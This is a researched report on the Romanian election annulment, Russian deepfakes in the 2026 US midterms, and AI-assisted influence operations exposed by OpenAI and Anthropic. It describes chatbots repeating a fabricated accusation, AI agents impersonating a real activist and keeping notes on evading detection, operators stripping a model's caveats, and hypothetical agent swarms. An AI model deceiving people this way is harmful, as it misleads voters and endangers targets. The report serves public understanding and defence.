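On 14 February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that Romania had cancelled its election on the "flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency" and under pressure from its neighbours. He added that a democracy was not very strong if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it.

Vance was largely right about Russia, since the SRI had admitted how little it knew about the attackers. But he ignored the undeclared spending, which would have broken Romanian law whoever was behind it. His second argument was weaker. Limits on campaign money exist because even small sums can be unfair when rivals and voters don't know about them.

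Marcel Ciolacu, Romania's prime minister, replied that the authorities were committed to free and fair elections. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that Vance's speech sounded like an attempt to pick a fight with Europe. Neither addressed the complaint about evidence, and releasing more detail from the investigation would have served Romania better.

### The rerun

In March 2025 the Constitutional Court also upheld Georgescu's exclusion from the new election. *The presidential elections of 2024/2025* (Andreescu, 2025) examines the ruling critically. No court had convicted Georgescu of anything. In 2009 the Venice Commission had found that in most member states a candidate whose violations led to a cancelled vote could stand again.

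George Simion, a nationalist who campaigned with Georgescu's support, won the first round on 4 May with 41%. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6%. Georgescu and Simion together had won about 37% in November, so the annulment had not reduced the nationalist vote. Turnout was 53% in the first round, about the same as in November, and nearly 65% in the run-off. That suggests most Romanians still thought voting worthwhile, but people also vote out of anger, so turnout is a poor guide to trust in the Court or the intelligence services.

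By April 2025, new candidates were also making heavy use of Georgescu's TikTok campaigning methods, according to Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over*.

### The trials and the TikTok case

Prosecutors accused Peșchir of buying votes. They have also charged Georgescu, but for what he allegedly did after the annulment. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that Georgescu and Potra, a mercenary leader, are accused of planning to use men with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent. Their trial, with 20 other defendants, opened on 9 September 2026. A conviction would show that Georgescu was dangerous, as many Romanians already believed, but not that the first round had been unfair.

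When prosecutors announced those charges in September 2025, the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, also accused Russia of waging a hybrid campaign against Romania. Even if he was right, the Court had needed the evidence nine months earlier, when it annulled the election.

The European Commission has moved much more slowly than the Court. In December 2024 it opened a case under the Digital Services Act to establish whether TikTok had done enough to limit the risks to the Romanian election. Romanian officials had sent it classified documents about disinformation and bots. On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence and that other European elections might supply more. He said it was not trying to decide who should win. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*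 (2026) also reports that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok that November, but it concerned the "rabbit hole" effect of the app's feed, as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported, not the election. A ruling on Romania would establish whether TikTok had met its own obligations. TikTok could have breached them even if no foreign state was involved.

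## The American midterm elections of 2026

In 2024 three federal agencies publicly blamed Russia for the fake Bucks County ballot video. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Trump administration had closed two of the offices behind such warnings and cut back another. Russia again ran a covert campaign against Democrats. The elections gave a first indication of how the country copes when the federal government does less to counter foreign propaganda.

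### What the administration cut

From 2025 the administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the unit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that coordinated analysis of foreign influence campaigns. It also cut back CISA's election work.

According to a Bloomberg report, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), the administration argued that the FBI and intelligence units were curtailing free speech. This argument is strongest against the FBI, whose vague warnings to platforms in 2020 helped lead them to restrict a true story about Hunter Biden's laptop. It is weaker against the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which mainly dealt with other agencies. When officials label an opinion "Russian", they can still discredit Americans who share it, but the administration could have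 kept the center's analysts and limited its use of such labels.

Critics objected mostly to the timing. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told Bloomberg. He was worried about AI agents that can research an audience, make the content and distribute it. A White House spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, replied that the administration was prosecuting election crimes, strengthening the security of election infrastructure and protecting voters from fraud. Those measures do not cover fake videos about candidates.

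State officials complained of a more practical loss, the federal cybersecurity help they had relied on, according to *'Keeps me up at night'* (2026), a summary of another outlet's reporting by the left-leaning site Raw Story. Some no longer wanted the help. In June, Parks (2026) reported for NPR in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* that officials feared the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, would try to undermine results that President Trump disliked. A month later, Johnson (2026) described in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* how officials were taking legal precautions after firings at the federal Election Assistance Commission and a Justice Department warning about voter rolls. Restoring CISA's help would not by itself restore trust, since a county clerk who distrusts the agency may ignore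 an accurate warning.

Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote", as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). This was the shared impression of nearly a dozen election security experts whom CNN interviewed, not a measurement. The comparison is harsh because such channels hardly existed in 2016. Cooperation with technology companies had also weakened, according to DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026).

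### What the agencies knew and what the public heard

By September 2026, US intelligence agencies had concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorized another online campaign to deepen divisions among Americans. *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet NV's summary of a *New York Times* report, adds that officials thought it less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. Operation Overload, the pro-Russian network known for mass-produced fake videos, had attacked Democratic Senate candidates in nine states in two waves within a week. The videos, posted on X and Bluesky, alleged corruption and antisemitism, and some imitated CNN, the BBC or the *Times*.

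People familiar with the intelligence told Bloomberg that Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine, that China was targeting races that mattered to its relations with Washington, and that Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. They had seen no attempt to tamper with voting equipment or counts. The *Washington Post* reported in early October that the cuts had made these schemes harder to counter, as quoted in Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026).

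All of this reached the public through anonymous sources. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, were the first to discuss the findings under their own names. They had asked for a briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and spoke to reporters on 21 October. Warner said Russia "is going after Democrats" (Landay, 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). Because the briefing was classified, he could only point to press reports about AI-made attacks on two Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff in Georgia. Voters learned that Russia was active but got no evidence or examples from the government's own files.

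The White House and Clayton's office did not immediately answer Reuters's questions that day. As of the night before the election, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, could find no statement from Clayton, the FBI or CISA naming Russia as the source of the attacks. Shalev's newsletter is fiercely critical of Trump, and one writer's search can miss things. But CISA, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, also did not reply when the Associated Press asked about the new videos in late October. Trump did accuse China of election interference in a prime-time address that summer, but he was referring to the 2020 election.

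The press accounts do not explain the silence. Reuters noted that Trump had recently eased sanctions on Russia, which gives critics a reason to suspect a political motive. The silence may also have more innocent causes, since the offices that would have prepared a public warning no longer existed and officials may have judged that publicity would help a campaign they considered modest. The Obama administration hesitated to accuse Russia in 2016 partly because the accusation would help its own candidate, whereas an accusation in 2026 would have helped the president's opponents.

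Warner and Himes were also preparing for the opposite problem, a false official claim of foreign hacking, which they thought Trump might use to contest a defeat. They asked Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, to be reachable on election day, so that Himes could at least say on television that nobody had briefed him on any such attack (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The plan depended on the two lawmakers' access to the intelligence chiefs, which they said had improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Himes's statement would have done little to persuade Republicans, who had no more reason to trust the two Democrats on this than on Russia.

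### The Talarico video

Talarico, a former teacher, was running against the Republican Ken Paxton for a Senate seat that could decide which party controlled the chamber. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in September 2026 someone opened an X account under the name and photograph of a real former student of Talarico's, then left it unused for a month.

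On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, the account posted a video of a man who claimed that Talarico had sexually assaulted him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. The accusation was false, but Talarico did teach English there from 2011 to 2013. According to Shalev, 15 automated accounts shared the post at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up.

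More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Other reports give figures from half a million to 1.3 million, probably because they counted at different times. X counts views, not people, so fewer individuals saw the video, and nobody has published how many of them could vote in Texas.

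The first solid rebuttal came on 21 October, when a reporter for the fact-checking site Lead Stories reached the real former pupil by telephone (*Fact Check*, 2026). The man said that he was not the person in the video, that the video was "very bad AI", and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly. He thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page. A detection tool rated the two clips in the post as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but such tools make mistakes, and the man's denial is much better evidence. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, also published a debunking that day.

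Also on 21 October, the network analysis company Graphika attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that VIGINUM had documented. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who had recognized the Bucks County video, reached a similar conclusion. He found that accounts sharing the new material had earlier shared Storm-1516's stories, according to an Associated Press report, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The operation had told nearly the same story in 2024, when it stole the identity of a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, to accuse Walz of misconduct. Analysts first thought AI had produced the 2024 video, then decided that a person had played the student, according to the AI Incident Database. If the experts are right about the Talarico video, the operators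 made it without an actor.

Removal was only partly successful, and copies were still online a week after the first post, some with hundreds of shares. The Associated Press also described a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The newscast included pictures of a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

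In 2024 the federal government publicly blamed Russia for the Bucks County video a little over a day after it appeared. In 2026 a private company attributed the Talarico video about as quickly, and there is no sign that any federal agency did so in the 13 days before election eve.

For this video, the private response covered much of what federal agencies had done in 2024, but outsiders could not supply secret intelligence about who had ordered the campaign or a warning before the video appeared. Bucks County election officials had known what their own envelopes looked like, but no public official could say from direct knowledge what had happened in a classroom in 2012. Only Talarico and the man whose name the operators had stolen could do that, and voters might expect a candidate to deny such a charge.

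### How chatbots came to repeat it

NewsGuard tested several AI tools on the morning of 21 October, almost 24 hours after the post. When asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, the chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the invented accusation. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention it. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

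These systems could not have learned the claim in training, because developers train a model on text collected long before anyone uses it. For recent events, a chatbot relies on search. It turns the user's question into search terms, fetches matching pages, and writes an answer based on them. Usually the results include news reports, which the model can weigh against an anonymous post. But when Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October for Talarico's name with "former student" and "video", it found no matching reports from established outlets. When nobody else has written about a subject yet, the operators' material fills the gap, which researchers call a data void.

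The chatbot then makes the claim look more reliable, because users see an answer from a familiar company's product instead of a video from an obscure account on X. Only a user who opened the links under the AI Overview would have discovered that they did not support it.

The data void only partly excuses the answers. Someone had technically accused Talarico, so a flat "no" would also have been wrong. The systems could have replied that the only source was an unverified video from an unknown account, which was true even before anyone rebutted the video. Brandt, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly recommends that chatbots tell users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. This would be better than blocking new allegations until a major newspaper confirms them, because some turn out to be true, as the laptop story did. Google and Microsoft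 had announced election safeguards in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can lack context.

Chatbots do much better with older falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked several of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out that the premise was wrong. Fact-checkers had already addressed the story. The two tests used different questions and are not a controlled comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if a chatbot's answer depends on whether a reliable source has already addressed the claim.

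If so, speed matters more than the authority of the source. Even a federal agency working at its 2024 pace would have blamed Russia too late to change the chatbots' answers that morning. An earlier call to the former pupil might have changed them, if the search tools had picked up the resulting article quickly.

It is unclear whether Storm-1516 intended to reach chatbots or just benefited from how they work, but other Russian operators have clearly tried to reach them. Drozdiak describes a July 2026 report on tests by CASM Technology, a research laboratory, in which chatbots treated one propaganda group's falsehoods as reliable information in response to almost 500 of 3,000 questions. News publishers may be making it easier for propaganda to reach chatbots, because many of them stop AI companies from collecting their articles, usually to protect copyright, while propaganda sites have every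 reason to allow it.

### Effects on the vote

No one has measured whether the Talarico video changed any votes, and the result of the race can't show it. The effect is hard to measure because some people will have seen a copy or heard about the video from a friend, while others will have first seen it in an article calling it fake. Bloomberg's report raises the further difficulty that an operation may aim to change opinion on a subject such as aid to Ukraine rather than on a candidate.

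The election is also a poor test of the cuts. The federal effort was smaller, but officials thought the Russian campaign was smaller too, so a quiet result might reflect Moscow's choices. AI tools had also improved since 2024, and voters behave differently in midterms than in presidential elections. The clearest evidence against the cuts is the testimony of election officials who stopped getting information they used to get. Losing that information matters, but no one has shown that a missing warning led to a particular failure.

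An official assessment may eventually help, but probably not soon. The intelligence agencies' declassified study of the 2022 midterms is dated December 2023, 13 months after the vote. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that their study of the 2024 election, finished in 2025, found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered. That finding is narrow, because officials often reserve "interference" for tampering with votes or voting systems, and the study also concluded that Russia had run a significant campaign for Trump. The public learned of the study from anonymous sources in September 2026, six weeks before the midterms.

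## Influence operations run with AI

The people who attacked James Talarico used AI to make a video, then spread it through fake accounts as they would have spread a staged one. Other operators give AI more to do, using it to make content, plan and manage their work, and talk to people one at a time. Using AI to make content is common, but that content has mostly reached few people. Its use in planning and management gets less attention, but several of the best-documented operations of 2026 depended on it. The evidence on AI conversations with individuals comes mainly from experiments, plus a few real cases.

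Most of what outsiders know about real operations comes from the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both ban accounts they link to influence operations and publish reports on some of those operations. The reports cover only operators who used the companies' products and got caught.

### Making content

One customer can now use AI to produce political content on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, traces about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency's software had Claude rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different readers. Each site had its own account on X, and more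 than 250 fake accounts posted comments. Anthropic could not identify the agency's clients but thinks it took whichever side they paid for.

Hardly anyone responded. The network was also easy to recognize, because its sites shared hosting and several of them published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes on 11 September 2025.

A lone operator in the Bangladeshi district of Gaibandha automated the work further. The operator used a program to request 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude at a time, all favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube weeks ahead. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", wanted the stories to reach rural supporters who read little. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that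 they had spread further. OpenAI (2025) reported similarly limited reach for a Russian operation that made short videos with several AI tools. Its main X account for African audiences had 172 followers.

Operators who already had an audience gained more. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which several outlets then ran so that each seemed to confirm the others. Another person used Claude to write captions and voice-over scripts for a Russian state broadcaster, and at least one went on air. In one of the Russian state media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified and the operator told it to drop the caveats. Anthropic could not tell how much of these outlets' output came from AI.

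*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while their effect on public opinion remains in doubt. A shortage of articles rarely held these campaigns back. The French agency, for example, had thousands of articles but lacked readers.

### A think tank with unwitting staff

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about two operations that had found readers. The larger one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was Russian and worked across Latin America. Its centrepiece was the Social Research Center, whose supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The center described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region.

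The Russians hired and paid local researchers and told them what to study. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have worked in good faith, and that much of what the center published was their own research, not AI text. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) puts the total at more than 60 articles. OpenAI concluded that the Russians controlled the center, rather than just watching it, because they used ChatGPT to write about pay scales and whom to hire and fire.

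The most likely reason to pay for honest research on Indian emigrants in a campaign against Ukraine is that a center with real staff and publications can later introduce a false story without arousing suspicion. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had exposed a cruder Russian-linked front, the International Burke Institute, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel, but it published copied research and put academics' names on articles they had not written. Critics could refute it by asking the academics. UNICEF also denied being its partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Social Research Center's articles were harder to discredit because the research was honest.

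The operators also used older tricks alongside the center. In May 2026, according to their own reports, they emailed schools in Lima from a fake address, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events on Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with massacres of Polish civilians. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

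Other fakes exploited local troubles. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, another clip had a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

ChatGPT had a small part in most of this. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unnamed superior, though they also used it for forged "leaked" documents and audio scripts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", since the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI could confirm that the Peruvian and Polish articles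 existed, but it had only the operators' account of what happened in the schools.

The boasting also makes it harder to tell who the operators were. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier reports had tied that story to Politology, a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators may belong to Politology, or they may have been taking credit for a better-known group's work. OpenAI did not decide between the two. The company learned a great deal from office paperwork that the operators wrote with AI, and it would have had much less to report if they had written it without AI.

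### Fake journalists at real publications

In 2020 the people behind PeaceData set up a fake publication and hired real writers. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's report instead invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English and to draft emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, published by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

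The total overstates how many editors the operators fooled, because it includes articles that one outlet republished from another. One of the personas also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, although one had nearly two million Facebook followers. Many articles drew few comments.

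AI probably mattered more here than in the Russian case. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said AI had helped the Iranians produce language that read as authentic. Clumsy English used to give forgers away, as when the KGB wrote to African and Asian Olympic committees in the Ku Klux Klan's name. Editors can no longer rely on that clue. A phone or video call with an unknown contributor would be a better test, though cloned voices and faces are making that less reliable too.

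The same Iranian accounts also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but almost nobody noticed them. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a company running a campaign for hire, but could not name one.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category Three operation reaches both. In Category Four, news media outside the operation have carried its story, and in Category Five, prominent people have amplified it. A Category Six operation leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

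OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Polish politician's reaction fits the definition, and Johnson also cites the fact-checks and official denials. The table gives the companies' ratings for this and other cases.

| Operation | Main uses of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian front think tank in Latin America (OpenAI) | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |
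| Iranian fake journalists (OpenAI) | Polishing articles, emails to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, contracts, scoring staff | 4 |
| Three Iranian state institutions (Anthropic) | Manuals, personas, translation | 3 |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (Anthropic) | Briefings, testimony, files on critics | 3 |
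| Bangladeshi fake news videos (Anthropic) | Stories in batches | 3 |
| French agency's 70 news sites (Anthropic) | Rewriting news | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia (Anthropic) | Targeting voters, running fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian exiles' shared agent (Anthropic) | Impersonation, profiles, live chats | 2 |
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

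The highest-rated operations all had access to real media outlets. OpenAI reached the same conclusion from the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that stories placed in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than fake accounts did. Part of this pattern comes from the definition, since media coverage earns an operation a Four. But follower counts and comments show the same pattern, and nothing in the table suggests that heavier use of AI brought a higher rating.

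The scale records the furthest point a story reached, not how many people saw or believed it. Bolivia's denial shows that officials took the water rumour seriously enough to answer it, which was sensible during street protests, but it is little evidence of what people in La Paz thought. The low ratings also need care, because some of these operations might have climbed higher if Anthropic had not banned them while they were still being built up.

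### Planning and management

The Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic banned used Claude to help manage staff at Radio Lengo Songo, a local station in the Central African Republic. The staff produced material that presented Russian talking points as the work of Central African journalists. Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, helped draw up a scoring system for the staff's articles, and recommended which employees to keep. When Claude objected that the scores were politically biased, the operator gave the same criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a request apparently meant to get security forces to act against them.

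The Malaysian platform gave its clients a breakdown of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. A Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, compiled it by using Claude to combine census figures with millions of voter records. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts and let users choose how many artificial views a politician's post should receive. Its dashboards showed millions of views for one senior official, but the platform's own software had produced that figure. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

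One actor, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, kept a file of instructions that Claude reread in hundreds of sessions. Besides managing about 300 fake influencer accounts, this person used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with rules that neither should mention the Emirates. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about the result, because its summary of trends mentions testimony delivered at a live session, but the company says in the detailed account that it could not confirm the testimony reached its audience.

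In each of these cases a small team did planning that once needed a larger staff, and in doing so revealed its plans to an American company. The Iranian operators hid their location with VPNs but named their institutions and job titles in the conversation.

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, are a rare source on AI influence operations from outside the American companies. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed the documents, which a disgruntled employee seems to have leaked. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the firm claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. Goldstein has since put the material online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Defense One (2025) reported that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the firm in 2010, but noted that nobody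 had publicly confirmed direct government control.

The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that collects data on people, profiles each one and produces messages to suit them. The researchers concluded that GoLaxy had already run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Record reported that the 399 pages also pointed to possible work in the United States and included photographs of Americans. SC Media went further and wrote that the firm was using AI to influence American politicians.

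The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of what a Chinese contractor wanted to build for the state, but weaker evidence that the system worked. A profile of a politician shows interest in the politician, and a slide can describe a service the firm hoped to sell. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer whose models GoLaxy is said to use, released its first models only in late 2023. GoLaxy denied building a network of fake accounts, collecting data to target American officials, or working on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. But after reporters called, it began deleting references to its national security work from its website.

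### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations, run by a team that included Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

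The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. This matters because people can change a survey answer to be polite, but are less likely to give away money for that reason.

The researchers attributed the AI's advantage mainly to speed, because it can give someone more information in the same time. When they limited it to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

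That result matters for an AI agent posing as, say, a neighbour in Texas. People would soon suspect it if it answered in two seconds with five paragraphs of figures, so it would have to slow down and write less. It would then lose much of its advantage over the best human persuaders. But influence operations seldom employ world-class debaters, and an agent that was only as persuasive as a coached expert could hold thousands of conversations at once.

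### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot can also hide that it is trying to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people and gave some of them a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up. Others had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

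After eight weeks, the hidden argument had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 0.069, so the true effect may have been zero. The estimate covers everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including people who rarely raised the subject. The effect was about as small as that of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate, and it did not clearly grow over time. Earlier experiments in which people openly discussed conspiracy theories with an AI reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

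The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points. Measured in standard deviations, its effect was only about ten times that of the hidden argument, so the two comparisons presumably rest on different measures. The open conversation was far more effective on both. The gap may have narrowed since, because the effect of the open conversation seems to have been measured while it was fresh. The researchers counted people assigned to the open conversation as controls when they estimated the hidden effect, which suggests that the conversation took place after the eight weeks.

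The study is reassuring about the danger that a company or government might quietly slant a popular assistant, because each user's opinions would shift very little. A shift of 1 point among tens of millions of users could still matter in a close vote, but a change in opinion on basic income doesn't necessarily change a vote, and someone would probably notice a slant that lasted for months.

The result is less reassuring about fake people. The chatbot in the study had to wait for its subject to come up and argue without seeming to. A persona on a messaging app can raise the subject and argue forcefully, as long as it hides who is behind it. Neither study tested an agent that works for a foreign state, poses as a human and argues openly.

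Researchers at the University of Zurich let AI accounts argue for four months on a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. Members did not know they were talking to AI, and some accounts claimed invented experiences, for instance as a rape victim. The experiment became public in 2025, and few of the researchers' colleagues defended it. In the unpublished results, the AI comments won the award three to six times as often as human ones. Members of that forum are unusually willing to change their minds, and the researchers checked each comment before it was posted. Still, the experiment suggests that AI can remain persuasive while pretending to be human.

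### Agents in real conversations

The clearest real case of a hidden agent is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political wing, whose official media employed at least four of those involved. The operators copied a real activist's Telegram account, had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. It also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once.

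The agent had the trust that the activist had built with these people, a factor no experiment has tested. Anthropic did not report whether any of them changed their minds. The group also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and kept other files that sorted people by city, age and arrest record. The people in those files could be in danger if the Iranian government obtained the files, so the operation could harm its targets even if it persuaded no one.

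Other operators have kept a human in charge of the conversation. A Chinese operator, who Anthropic thought with low confidence was a contractor for state security, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and played an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. It refused some requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale. Finding a suitable person and winning their confidence takes much the same work whether the aim is to recruit a paid informant or to change a voter's mind.

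OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a social media influencer to criticize the United States. An influencer who is persuaded can pass the message on to their audience, much as the KGB hoped a newspaper editor would.

### Groups of agents

An operator could also set up many AI agents that share a goal, divide the work and respond to one another. Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using an artificial social network where some AI agents ran a campaign and others acted as ordinary users. The campaigners repeated and boosted each other's messages more when the researchers gave them more organization. Telling them only which agents were on their side produced nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote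 on a plan. The simulation shows that agents can coordinate with little instruction, but it doesn't show that people would believe them, because the ordinary users were AI models too.

Of the influence operations in use, the MEK-linked one comes closest to being autonomous. Its members shared a platform of Claude-based agents called "Viktor", and each workspace had memory files listing banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee approved the work and staff corrected it. The other large networks in Anthropic's report were more conventional. The thousand Malaysian accounts followed rules in ordinary software, and the French agency's sites ran a fixed routine.

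Anthropic has seen hackers give AI agents much more independence than influence operators do. In several cases, groups of agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from many victims in parallel, for hours or days, with little human supervision. Influence operators may be slower to adopt such agents because an agent can tell at once whether a password works but gets no such clear signal that a reader has changed their mind.

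Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that swarms of AI agents could keep lasting identities, remember past exchanges, vary their wording and adjust to people's reactions, until a view with little support appears to be the common one. Such a swarm would be hard to find by current methods. Investigators caught the French agency's sites because they published nearly the same text at nearly the same time, and they recognized many of the Pentagon's fake accounts by their mechanical posting times. Agents that varied their wording and timing would leave fewer such clues. Nobody has publicly documented a swarm like this in a real influence operation, though its design would make it difficult to document.

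### What AI companies can see

An AI company often sees an influence operation before it reaches the public. Anthropic, for example, can read the plan, target list and drafts, and may ban the account at that point. Social media platforms usually find an operation only after it has begun to post.

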